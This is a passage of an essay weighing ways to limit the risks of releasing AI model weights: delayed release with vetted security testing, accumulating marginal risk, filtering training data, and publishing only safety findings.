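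A developer can also delay publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used a two-week delay to test the model with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to find problems in a model, but not to fix vulnerable software around the world. A developer could wait longer, until the release would add little to what people can already do with other models. Bengio and colleagues call the risk a release adds its marginal risk, and warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. A delay also protects people only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

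Developers could also filter a model's training data so that the model they release lacks the dangerous knowledge. Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

The most cautious option is to publish only safety findings. In Gan's scenario, if sharing them made safety research 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%, or to 63% if the labs did not respond by racing faster. Publishing only these findings gives criminals little help, but it doesn't create new competitors or reduce the advantage of being first. Some findings are also hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable.
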